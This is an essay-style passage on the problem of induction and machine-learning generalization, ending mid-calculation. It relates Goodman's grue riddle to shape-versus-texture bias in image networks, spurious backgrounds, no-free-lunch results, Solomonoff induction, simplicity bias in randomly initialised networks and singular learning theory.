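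Robert Geirhos, Matthias Bethge and colleagues made pictures in which the two rules, classifying by shape and classifying by texture, give different answers. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes one of them, a cat's silhouette filled with the cracked grey skin of an elephant. People almost always answered by shape, while four networks tended to answer by texture. The researchers then trained one of the architectures on pictures repainted in the styles of various paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Of its answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share matching the shape rose from 22% to 81%. The architecture could evidently learn to use shape, but training on ordinary photographs did not require it to.

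It is less clear that people were right to call the elephant-skinned cat a cat. No such animal exists, so the picture may have no correct label. Buckner makes the same point about adversarial examples. Silhouettes are a fairer test, because a silhouette made from a photograph of a cat has a correct label.

Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a large test of this kind in *iScience* in September 2026. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories to produce images that included solid black silhouettes, patches of texture such as fur with no outline, and rows of many small objects that kept the internal detail but destroyed the usual outline. The team compared human volunteers with more than 200 networks that differed in architecture and training. When only the silhouette could identify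 the object, the networks consistently did worse than people, and none of them reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions. As an example of the errors, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) mentions cats that were classified as a "crossword puzzle".

Voss (2026) reports in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* that the study's leading explanation is that networks train on huge image collections in which texture and label reliably occur together. If this is right, the agreement among 200 networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because triangulation requires methods with independent faults, and networks that learn from similar photographs can all acquire the same fault.

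The contrast between shape and texture is also less sharp than it was in 2018. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) describes a set of 120,000 images of computer-modelled objects with substituted textures. When the outline was the only cue to an object's shape, five leading networks identified the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. People identified the shape in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%. The tests differed, because people had instructions to go by shape or by texture and the networks did not. But the networks would score only 61% even if either answer counted as correct. A network can prefer shape to texture and still be much worse than a person at recognizing shapes.

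Training can change which features a classifier relies on. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on images that imitate how human sight matures from infancy, starting out blurred and low in contrast. Blur removes fine texture and leaves large outlines, and the resulting networks relied far more on shape. People's preference for shape may come partly from similar early experience.

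### Water birds on land

Backgrounds, like textures, can mislead a network. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues built a widely used test by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They put most of the water birds on water and most of the land birds on land. Networks trained on these pictures tend to rely on the background, and often misclassify a water bird that appears on land. Whether the network is at fault depends on what it could have learned from its training pictures.

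Suppose every water bird in the training pictures had been on water and every land bird on land. "Water bird" and "bird on water" would then be rival projections, like the two rules for the corner pixel. Both would fit every training picture, but they would classify a gull in a car park differently. People choose "water bird" because they know what the label means and have seen gulls in car parks.

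In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland argue that a learner's "information vantage point", meaning all the information it already has, limits how well it can predict. They describe an ideal predictor for any vantage point and prove that another method can outperform it only to the extent that the method's code contains additional information about the data. On that view, a person who classifies the gull correctly may have reasoned no better than the network. The person had information about birds that the network never received, and the remedy is to supply it, for instance by adding pictures of gulls in car parks to the training data.

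Sagawa and colleagues' training set does contain some of this information. Of its 4,795 pictures, 56 show a water bird on land and 184 show a land bird on water. In Goodman's terms, these 240 pictures violate the background rule. A large network can still classify every training picture correctly by using the background for most of them and memorizing the 240 exceptions. But a rule based on the bird has no exceptions, so if a network learns the background rule and memorizes the exceptions instead, it is reasonable to attribute the poor use of evidence to the learner.

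A good learner may still use the background. A blurred bird in front of water might have an outline that is three times as likely for a land bird as for a water bird. In the training set, water backgrounds occurred with water birds 1,057 times and with land birds 184 times, a ratio of nearly six to one. If background and outline are treated as independent evidence, the odds are about two to one in favour of a water bird. "Water bird" is therefore the best answer if new pictures come from the same source as the old ones.

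Now suppose that in the new pictures each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. The background then carries no information about the kind of bird, and "land bird" is the better answer for the same picture. Nobody can tell from the training set which of these situations the network will face. Engineers who know that the mix of backgrounds will change, but train the network as if it won't, are responsible for the resulting errors.

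### Natural kinds and natural properties

The philosophers W. V. Quine and David Lewis both looked for a basis for the preference for "green" that is deeper than habits of speech. Quine argued in "Natural Kinds" (1969) that people are born with a sense of which things are similar, and that natural selection shaped it. Creatures whose sense of similarity led them to false expectations tended to die before they could reproduce. On this account, the entrenchment of "green" is more than a historical accident. Quine knew that his argument relies on biology, which itself depends on induction, but he accepted this circularity because he thought nobody can justify science from outside it.

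The experiments with altered pictures show that features outside the human sense of similarity can support good predictions. As Buckner points out, Quine's argument allows for this. It gives people some reason to trust the similarities they notice, but it does not show that other predicates are unfit for induction. Quine even expected mature sciences to gradually replace the inborn sense of similarity with the predicates of their most successful theories. By his pragmatic standard, those predicates could include a pattern that people do not notice, provided it kept predicting well.

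In the *iScience* study, people recognized silhouettes that the networks failed to recognize. This seems more favorable to Quine, but the test gave people an advantage. Its categories were everyday human ones, such as cats and cars, which people may have formed partly by grouping things with similar outlines.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland raise a more basic problem for any appeal to evolution. Imagine infinitely many creatures, each born with a fixed response to every situation. Each day they all face one situation, and those with the wrong response die. If all sets of responses were equally common at first, the survivors will do no better than chance in the next new situation, however many days they have lived through. Survivors can generalize only if the original population already favoured some sets of responses over others. Ebtekar and colleagues think that real biology met this condition,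 because molecules form simple computing mechanisms more readily than complicated ones. Selection would then have worked on a bias it did not create. Selection also could not have removed creatures that group stones by grue if t is still in the future, because they behave exactly like the others until t.

Lewis replied in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) that a few properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and that sharing them makes things objectively alike. Other properties are more natural the more simply they can be defined in terms of these. Green needs a complicated definition, but grue needs a more complicated one, which includes the definitions of green and blue as well as a date. Green is therefore closer than grue to the properties that physics describes, which breaks the symmetry between the two vocabularies without appealing to history.

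For pictures, the same measure does not clearly favour the features people use. A simple texture, such as fine stripes at a certain spacing, has a fairly short definition in terms of light and dark. The definition of "cat-shaped" would be far longer because it has to cover cats that are sitting, curled up or seen from behind. The hidden patterns may take millions of weights to specify, so they could rank last, but some textures would rank ahead of shape.

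A defender of Lewis could answer that the natural property here is being a cat, since common ancestry explains why cats share so many traits. But then outline, fur and hidden pattern are all signs of the animal's kind, and the naturalness of the kind does not determine which sign will remain reliable when the pictures change. Lewis's measure also depends on a privileged vocabulary for comparing definitions. Physics might provide one for emeralds, but an image classifier starts from pixel values, and a property with a short definition in physics may take many steps to compute from pixels.

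## Three known values of an unknown function

Lewis needed a privileged vocabulary because the length of a definition depends on the words available. The same problem arises in deciding which of several mathematical functions is simplest. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland illustrate it with a function so small that one can count every possibility.

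The function's inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic is modulo 19, so the numbers start again at 0 after 18. For example, 15 + 6 is 2, and −1 is the same as 18. A learner knows three values of the function, f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0).

Most people would guess 0, because the rule f₁(x) = x fits all three values. But so does this one:

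f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

At 4, 8 and 11 one of the brackets is zero, so the product is zero and f₂ returns x. At 0 the product is −352, which is 9 modulo 19, so f₂(0) = 9. Because 19 is prime, the product is zero modulo 19 only at 4, 8 and 11, so the two rules give different values at the other sixteen inputs.

These are only two of the candidates. Each of the sixteen unknown outputs could be any of 19 numbers, so 19¹⁶ (about 288 quintillion) functions fit the data. For each possible value of f(0), including 0 and 9, exactly 19¹⁵ of these functions give that value.

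### Small classes of functions

Classical learning theory seems to give a reason to prefer f₁, because its guarantees are stronger for smaller classes of rules. The rule f₁ belongs to the class of straight lines, a₁x + a₀, which has only 19² = 361 members because each coefficient can take 19 values. The rule f₂ expands to x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, so it belongs to the class of polynomials of degree at most three, which has 19⁴ = 130,321 members.

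Nineteen members of the larger class fit the three known values. They are the functions x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with c running from 0 to 18. Each gives a different value of f(0), and together they cover every possible value, so a learner that considers all nineteen equally likely has learned nothing about f(0).

However, f₂ also belongs to a small class, the polynomials of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Like the class of lines, this class has 361 members, and exactly one of them fits the data. A learner restricted to either class could work out its rule from f(4) and f(8) alone and then predict f(11) correctly. So neither the size of the class nor success on a new case is a reason to prefer f₁ to f₂.

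An obvious objection is that the second class is rigged, since Ebtekar and colleagues looked at the data before choosing x³ − 4x². They admit this but ask why that class feels tailored to the data when the class of lines does not. The objection has some force, because only 19 of the 361 classes that can be formed by fixing the coefficients of x³ and x² in advance contain a function that fits all three values. Someone who chose lines beforehand has therefore passed a test that most classes fail, but anyone who had chosen x³ − 4x² beforehand would have passed it too.

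Which class does better depends on whether the truth is f₁, which favors the class of lines, or f₂, which favors the other class. Learning theory gives a reason to choose a small class but does not determine which one. Always choosing the lowest degree is not safe either. The function that returns 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for all others is easy to describe in words, but as a polynomial modulo 19 it has degree 18, the highest that any function on these inputs can need.

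### No free lunch

The same count works for any finite problem. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has seen the outputs for m of the inputs. Then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations, and for any unobserved input, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give each possible output. A learner that has only the data cannot tell these functions apart. Any prediction it makes for that input is right for one function in k, so no method does better than guessing when averaged over all functions.

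This is a simple "no-free-lunch" theorem. David Wolpert published a well-known version in 1996, in which every learner averages 50% on unseen examples of yes-or-no problems. The theorem also applies to a Bayesian, who assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them on the evidence. If she starts by giving all functions equal probability, she ends up giving equal probability to all those that fit the evidence, and 1/19 to each value of f(0). Drawing functions at random and testing them on held-back values does not help, because a function that passes is still equally likely to take any value on unchecked inputs.

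*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) replies that the average is misleading because almost all the data sets in it look like noise, unlike real ones. The paper measures how noise-like a data set is by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program in a fixed language that produces the data. Few data sets have a program much shorter than themselves. At most one string of bits in 512 has one that is at least ten bits shorter.

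A classifier can compress a data set's labels, because the better it predicts them, the fewer bits are needed to record its errors. Goldblum and colleagues prove that when labels are random, no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing on a large enough data set. In their experiments, networks compressed the labels of most of the real data sets, so those labels were not random. Like the data, the networks also seemed biased toward low complexity. Convolutional networks designed for images generalized even on tables about advertising clicks and flight delays that the researchers had rearranged as images. GPT-3 and language models whose weights were still random both favoured number sequences that short formulas generate.

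This is a good explanation of why the no-free-lunch average has little bearing on ordinary machine learning. It does not help the gemologist, because her records from before t compress equally well under the green hypothesis and the grue hypothesis. If the argument is that future data will be simple because past data were, it relies on induction.

Ebtekar and colleagues make that last point precise by applying the same count to a series of problems. Suppose a learner has met many problems like the one about f(0) and eventually learned the whole function in each case. Each of the 19¹⁹ possible functions (about 2 × 10²⁴) can be given a number, so the learner's history is itself a function, from a problem's place in the series to the number of its solution. The theorem also applies to this function. Even if the first hundred solutions were all straight lines, each of the 19¹⁹ functions comes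 next in an equal share of the possible continuations. A record of success, whether for straight lines or for the word "green", therefore cannot justify a bias unless the learner already has a bias about how to use such records.

### Short programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff answered by building a bias towards short programs into the starting probabilities, an approach Leonid Levin later made rigorous. If a universal computer, which can run any program, is fed coin flips in place of a program, the flips have a 2⁻ᴸ chance of spelling out a particular program L bits long, so short programs turn up far more often than long ones. M(x) is the probability that the computer's output begins with the bits x. After observing x, *Solomonoff induction* assigns a probability of M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1. Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter defend the method in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal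 Induction* (2011) as a gold standard for induction, arguing that it respects both Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits and Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple ones.

M's total loss is bounded on any sequence that a program can print. A predictor's loss at each step depends on the probability it gave to what happened, and is zero for a probability of 1, one bit for 1/2, and ten bits for 1/1024. If a 20-bit program prints the whole sequence, M gives the sequence a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, so M's total loss never exceeds 20 bits, however long the sequence is.

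To apply this to emeralds, write 1 for each green stone and 0 for each blue one, in the order people examine them. One program prints 1s forever. Another prints 1s up to t and 0s afterwards. Suppose the second program is 30 bits longer because it has to specify t, which makes its weight about a billion times smaller. Observations before t never change that ratio, since both programs predict them perfectly. If these were the only two programs, Solomonoff induction would favor green after t by about a billion to one.

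A second computer could run every program as the first one does but flip all the output bits after t. It would also be universal. On this computer the short program prints the grue sequence and the long one prints only 1s, so the odds are a billion to one in favour of grue. This is the earlier swap of e for e′, applied to programs instead of features.

Defenders of the method cite the *invariance theorem*. Changing the computer changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, which is the length of the program that lets one computer simulate the other. In this example the constant is about 30 bits. That is negligible over a million varied observations, but it determines the prediction for the first emerald after t.

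*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much damage a bad choice of computer can do. When Solomonoff induction predicts a fixed sequence, it makes at most as many errors as the length of the shortest program for that sequence. On some universal computers, every program is longer than m bits, so this bound doesn't limit the number of errors in the first m predictions. Most of the paper's results concern AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's method to choose actions. On some computers, AIXI initially gives so much weight to the possibility that departing from an arbitrary policy would bring zero reward forever that it follows the policy as long as the policy yields a little reward. It therefore never collects the evidence that would correct it. One could require that the chosen computer and a reference computer be able to imitate each other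 with short programs, but Leike and Hutter point out that someone then has to choose the reference computer.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gave a reason to worry less about the choice of language. People who have only the words "grue" and "bleen" can define "green" once and reuse the definition, so their descriptions get longer by a fixed amount or, at worst, a modest factor. The number of examples a learner needs depends on the length of its hypotheses, so the choice of vocabulary makes little difference for large and complicated problems. He calls grue a "small-n effect", where n is the size of the problem. The choice still matters when one language can express less than another. For example, Newton's mechanics would look like an enormous table of numbers to someone without differential equations.

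Aaronson grants that vocabulary could matter for predicting the colour of emeralds, and he thinks that why grue goes "against the grain of the world" is a question more about the world than about words. He thereby concedes the case that Goodman cared about. Needing a few more examples matters little when examples can decide between two hypotheses, but no example from before t can decide between green and grue. Aaronson's argument also relies on the classical guarantee, which applies only when all the examples come from a single source. He regards this restriction as the guarantee's most serious drawback.

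### Information vantage points

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that one can present any preference as a preference for simplicity by designing a code that gives short names to whatever one favours. So they stop looking for absolute simplicity. Following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, they ask which prediction methods are *accessible*, meaning that a learner could obtain them.

They measure accessibility by the length of the shortest instruction that leads to a piece of information. To point someone to *Hamlet*, one could recite the whole play, send a compressed file, or give a web address. If they know the play, its name is enough. The length depends on the person's vantage point, meaning what they already have.

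Formally, the universal computer gets a second tape containing the learner's background information, b. Let Mᵇ(x) be the probability that the computer's output begins with x when it runs on coin flips and can consult b. If b contains a programming language or a trained network, a program can use it for the price of its address. The paper's main theorem gives the exact form of the limit mentioned earlier, that a rival can beat this ideal predictor only by as much as its code adds to what is known about the data:

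L(Mᵇ, x) − L(μₚ, x) ≤ MIᵇ(p : x) + c

- L is the total charge, in bits, for a method's predictions of the sequence x.
- μₚ is the rival method, and p is its code.
- MIᵇ(p : x) is the information about x that p adds to b. It equals L(Mᵇ, x) − L(Mᵖᵇ, x), the saving that the ideal predictor would make if it could consult p as well as b.
- c is a constant that depends only on the computer.

The proof uses an ideal predictor with access to p. This predictor can run the rival method, so it does at least as well as the rival, up to a constant. Giving it access to b as well can make it worse by at most another constant. Up to these constants, the rival's lead over Mᵇ is therefore no bigger than the lead of an ideal predictor with access to both p and b, and that lead is MIᵇ(p : x) by definition.

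A second theorem in the paper shows that a short program is unlikely to write code that contains much new information about x, even if it uses random numbers. An engineer therefore can't expect to invent a much better method without first getting more information.

None of this implies that the next emerald will be green. Suppose a rival's code contains the grue hypothesis with the right date, and the first emerald after t is blue. The ideal predictor then incurs a loss of about 30 bits, while the rival incurs none. This is consistent with the theorem, because the rival's code contained true information that b lacked. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that their ideal predictor may be wrong, and they coin "saferous", a term modelled on "grue", for AI behaviour that is safe only while some condition holds. They claim only that no realistic alternative would do substantially better.

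No computer can run the theorem's ideal predictor exactly, because that would require working out which of infinitely many programs ever produce output. The theorem also applies only when the predictor may give probabilities. If it must choose 0 or 1, and the next bit is always the one it did not choose, it is wrong every time, whereas one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" would be right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally, but they leave a theorem for scoring 0-or-1 predictions to future work.

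### Accessible methods and entrenched predicates

Ebtekar and colleagues use accessibility to answer their own puzzle about the rigged class. A short program can pick out f₁ after seeing only f(4) = 4, but no short program could pick out f₂ before seeing all three values, because it would need equivalent information from another source. This seems to me the best account of what is wrong with the class built on x³ − 4x². But it assumes that the learner's background is ordinary arithmetic. A learner whose background already gave a short name to the product (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) could pick out f₂ with a program almost as short as the one for f₁.

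The paper counts a method as accessible if it is simple or established. Its example of an established method is an automated search that tries many network architectures and keeps the best predictor. Established methods resemble Goodman's entrenched predicates in that both owe their status to what people did earlier and both can pass it on to new ones. A new method, for example, is accessible if a short program can build it from existing parts.

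The accident objection therefore also returns. Ebtekar and colleagues note that the Transformer is easy to reach today but would have seemed inaccessible in 1960. They leave open how much of its design is a historical accident and how much follows from the task of predicting language.

But accessibility depends on what a learner possesses, whereas entrenchment depends on what people have projected. Goodman made "grue" far more accessible by publishing the riddle, but did very little to entrench it. After seventy years of commentary, anyone with a web connection can find the definition, sometimes with a date already filled in, so a short instruction now leads to it. Yet almost nobody has ever used the word to predict the colour of a stone.

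The defence that "green" is still easier to reach because it turns up everywhere depends on how the background information is arranged. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible book. Directions to a particular book there would be about as long as the book itself, so nothing is accessible unless the librarians have put a few favourites on display. In real libraries and programming languages, the items with short names are often the ones people use most. Accessibility comes closest to entrenchment here, since past use affects what is easy to reach.

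Goodman justified his rules by appealing to settled practice, while Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a learner can't be expected to beat methods it has no way of obtaining. Their approach also discounts grue by degrees, but under Goodman's rules the better entrenched hypothesis overrides it.

The gradual discount avoids one of the complaints about entrenchment that Scorzato makes in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*. He argues that an old theory patched with many special corrections would be better entrenched than a simple and accurate new one, although scientists would choose the new one. If we count bits, every patch adds to the total. He also asks how to count past projections, and whether an experiment repeated at home thousands of times a day should weigh as much as one that took physicists twenty years to prepare.

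### Using measurement to restrict the language

Scorzato thinks Kolmogorov complexity can't guide the choice of theories because it depends on language. His example is even simpler than grue. He collects all the assumptions of a theory, however complicated, into one quantity, Ξ, defined so that the theory is true exactly when Ξ = 0. The theory then has a single, very short assumption.

His remedy is to restrict which reformulations count. Two versions of a theory are equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision. A theory's *epistemic complexity* is the length of its assumptions in the shortest equivalent version. Scientists should drop a theory if another is at least as simple and at least as accurate, and clearly better in one respect. The test for direct measurement, that a single reading must not split into separate ranges, is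 meant to stop people from treating Ξ as directly measurable.

He tries this out on a satirical conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. Its believers have to assume that people rarely lie, except that those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld always do. They could define "Ξ-people" as everyone else and say only that Ξ-people rarely lie, which is as short as the ordinary assumption. But to use the new word throughout science without losing accuracy, they would have to know which respondents to every survey on any subject claimed to have lived in Bielefeld, and nobody has recorded that.

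In the modulo-19 example, one could make f₂ look simple by replacing the output y with a new quantity:

y′ = y − (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

In this notation f₂ becomes y′ = x. Suppose an instrument shows that y is 9 but can narrow x only to 0, 1 or 2. Then y′ is 0, 10 or 3. These values don't form a single range, so by Scorzato's test nobody has measured y′ directly. But if x is known exactly, y′ is as precise as y and the test no longer favours f₁. Neural networks receive their inputs as exact numbers, so the test could matter for them only earlier, when someone chooses the sensors that produce those numbers.

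### Doubts about the ideal predictor

In *Solomonoff induction*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) questions whether an ideal method that nobody can run offers any guidance. He starts from an argument that Hilary Putnam used against Carnap in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by calculating the predictor's probabilities at each step and choosing a next bit that it gave a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence, since it can run the predictor, but the predictor never learns the pattern. Therefore no method that a computer can run is guaranteed to learn every computable pattern, and this includes every practical approximation of the ideal method.

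Sterkenburg also doubts that the guarantee comes from simplicity. Solomonoff's method eventually learns every computable pattern because it gives each one some weight from the start. Any weighting that includes every pattern would work, even one that favours grue. Any prediction method that a computer can run also counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, given a suitable choice of universal computer and time limit. Ebtekar and colleagues' suggestion that the leading AI systems roughly approximate it therefore has little content until they specify the computer.

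The vantage point is meant to specify the computer by equipping it with the information that the learner has. I think this meets part of the objection. It rules out methods that depend on next year's data, whichever computer one starts with. But it doesn't settle how to arrange the information, and a difference of a few dozen bits between green and grue is enough to reverse the prediction. Sterkenburg suspects that any argument for a particular universal computer is really an argument for a particular inductive bias. He would prefer researchers to find out which bias a given method has and which kinds of data suit it. He reads the simplicity bias measured in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) in the same way, as a fact about certain networks that leaves open when such a bias is appropriate.

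## Boolean functions computed by randomly initialised networks

For very small networks, researchers can measure the kind of bias Sterkenburg has in mind by counting how often each function appears. They give a network random weights, record which function it computes, and repeat this many times. If a function appears often, the network is biased towards it before seeing any data.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argued in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that randomly initialised networks should be biased towards simple functions. Many settings of the weights can compute the same function, and they expected functions with short descriptions to have far more settings than others. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* whether this bias explains what trained networks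 do with inputs they have not seen.

### Counting functions

The networks take seven bits as input and return one bit, so each computes a Boolean function. There are 128 possible inputs, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Listing a function's outputs in order, from input 0000000 to input 1111111, gives a string of 128 bits.

Mingard and colleagues' main network had ten layers of 40 units. They drew its weights 100 million times from a normal distribution centred on zero. The frequencies of the resulting functions roughly followed a curve on which the most common function accounts for about 1% of draws and the tenth most common for about 0.1%. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice.

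No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so K is a substitute based on a compression method by Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv. The method reads through a string and counts the distinct patterns needed to build it. K is the average of this count read forwards and backwards, multiplied by 7 (the base-2 logarithm of 128). A string of all 0s or all 1s has a K of 7 by definition, and the most irregular strings in the samples reached 179. Other measures of complexity gave similar results.

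The frequencies fit a bound from earlier work:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. The idea behind the bound is that a short program can describe the network's layout and rank its functions by frequency. Any function near the top of the ranking can then be described briefly by its rank, so a function with no short description cannot be near the top.

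The bound is only an upper limit, and some simple functions fall far below it. In a version with five input bits, a low-complexity function whose outputs repeat the pattern 1001 never appeared in 100 million draws. This function returns 1 exactly when its last two inputs are equal, so it is the negation of "exclusive or", the operation in the corner-pixel rule x ⊕ y. A function whose outputs repeat 0011 copies one of its inputs. The compression measure rates both functions as simple, so it misses something about which functions these networks readily compute.

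In the emerald example, the green rule copies one input, e, while the grue rule is an "exclusive or" of e and whether the date is past T. Random weights therefore probably favour green by more than a comparison of description lengths would suggest. But a network that received e′ instead of e would favour grue for the same reason.

### From frequencies to predictions

Suppose the training data give the correct outputs for 64 of the 128 possible inputs. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit them. Discarding every random network that gets any of the 64 wrong doesn't change the relative frequencies of the remaining functions, so a function that was a thousand times as common as another still is. This is Bayes' rule in its simplest form, and the prediction for an unseen input is the output that most of the remaining networks give.

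Very few random networks fit all 64 examples, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the result instead of sampling it. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability of about (1 − ε)ᵐ. At each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions, then multiplied the average by how often random networks produce functions of that complexity.

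They compared the estimates with networks trained by a variant of gradient descent from 1,000 different starting points and training sets. The estimates captured the main trends in the complexity of the learned functions as the target's complexity and the size of the training set varied. That is impressive for such a crude calculation, though the comparison covers distributions of complexity and not the answers that individual networks give.

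The training inputs were also a random selection from all 128. In the emerald problem, every missing input comes after a certain date. A closer parallel would be to train on the 64 inputs that begin with 0 and test on the 64 that begin with 1.

### Larger initial weights

Mingard and colleagues tested whether a bias towards simplicity causes good generalization or merely accompanies it. They weakened the bias by raising the spread of the initial weights, σ, from 1 to 8. Their units used the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1. In deep tanh networks, large weights produce a "chaotic" regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

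Even at σ = 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as common as the average function. This was no longer enough to offset the number of complex functions, which roughly doubles with every extra bit of complexity. At σ = 1, the frequency of each function roughly halves with every extra bit, so the two effects cancel and random networks produce simple and complex functions in similar numbers. If the frequency instead fell as 2^(−0.8K), where K is the complexity in bits, a function with a K of 20 would still be 2⁸⁰ times as common as one with a K of 120. But the functions with a K of 120 would together be 2²⁰, or about a million, times as common as those with a K of 20.

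Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network until they were right on all 64 training inputs. When the target function was simple, the networks that started with large weights made many more errors on the other 64 inputs than those that started with small weights. The large-weight networks typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the small-weight networks learned simpler ones. When the target was very complex, both did badly. A network can do worse than guessing on the parity function, which returns 1 when an odd number of input bits are 1. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that gains on simple targets are balanced by losses on others.

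The bias also depends on the type of unit. In networks whose units turn negative sums into zero, it hardly changed when the weights grew. For tanh networks of unlimited depth and width, Mingard and colleagues show that all functions become equally likely as the weights grow, so the bias disappears.

Larger weights and more layers also increased errors on photographs from CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. This evidence is less direct, because the researchers could not calculate the Bayesian prediction for networks of that size. They offer simplicity as an explanation of why large networks generalize at all, but they think other biases, introduced by training itself, are probably more important for the recent progress of large language models.

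### Narrow networks inside wide ones

In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) prove a related result without using description lengths. They consider a learner that keeps drawing random weights for a wide network until the network fits all N training examples. They assume that some narrow network, the "teacher", gives the right answer on every input.

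Let p be the probability that a single draw of the wide network computes the same function as the teacher. The learner will need about 1/p draws at most, on average, so it is in effect choosing from a list of about 1/p functions that it drew up before seeing the data. The classical guarantee for small classes then applies, and the learner needs

N > (−log p + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε

examples to have an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

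The wide network can compute the same function as the teacher if some of its hidden units copy the teacher's and the rest have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of the remaining units can then have any values. Suppose there are 100 inputs, the teacher has 5 hidden units, the wide network has 1,000, and each weight takes one of four values, including zero. The wide network has 101,000 weights, but only 1,500 need particular values: the 500 that lead into the copied units and the 1,000 that lead out of the hidden layer. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 21,000 examples are enough. A guarantee that counted every weight would require 1.4 million examples.

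The theorem requires that a narrow teacher exists. For a common image network with a 30% error rate on ImageNet, Buzaglo and colleagues estimate that a teacher one eighth as wide, with about 241,000 weights, would account for that performance. They cannot confirm that such a teacher exists, because narrow networks are hard to train even when good weights exist.

Like the classical guarantee, this one covers only inputs from the training source, so it does not distinguish x from x ⊕ y if that source contains no yellow corners.

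### Random networks and trained networks compared

If trained networks generalize because most of the weight settings that fit the data generalize, then random networks that fit the data should do about as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein tested this in 2024 with at most 32 training examples, and the random networks did worse. In 2026, Yang and colleagues used much more data and found that, in many of their models, most networks that fit the data matched or beat carefully trained ones.

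Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They used networks in which every weight is +1 or −1 and borrowed a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The method moves through the possible settings by flipping a few weights at a time, and gradually becomes less likely to return to accuracy combinations it has already visited often. The table gives results for their basic network, which has about 76,000 weights. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothing. Guessing would score 10% on either data set.

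| Data set | Training examples | Typical random network that fits them | Gradient descent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

The gap shrinks with more data but is still substantial at 600 examples, and for a deeper network on MNIST it widened between 300 and 600. Gradient descent evidently has its own bias, which matters most when examples are scarce. Pakman and colleagues warn that their networks are small and, unlike ordinary networks, restrict weights to two values. Their test images also came from the same source as the training images.

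### How tightly the data pin down a solution

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, is another explanation of why some solutions have more weight settings than others. It applies to Bayesian learners whose *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces, varies smoothly with the weights. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) defines the theory's central quantity, λ, using the volume of nearby weight settings with a loss within ε of the solution's. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ.

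In a network with two weights, let w₁ and w₂ be their distances from their values at the solution. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with a loss below ε fill a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, w₂ can vary freely, so these settings fill a strip of width 2√ε and λ is 1/2. In general, λ is half the number of weights when the data determine every weight separately, and it is lower when some weights, or combinations of them, can change without affecting the loss.

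After n examples, a Bayesian learner has largely ruled out settings whose average loss is more than about 1/n above the best. Putting ε = 1/n into the volume gives n^(−λ), which is roughly the weight that the region around a solution retains. For two solutions with equal loss, λ values of 10 and 20, and a million examples:

- λ = 10 gives (10⁶)⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁰.
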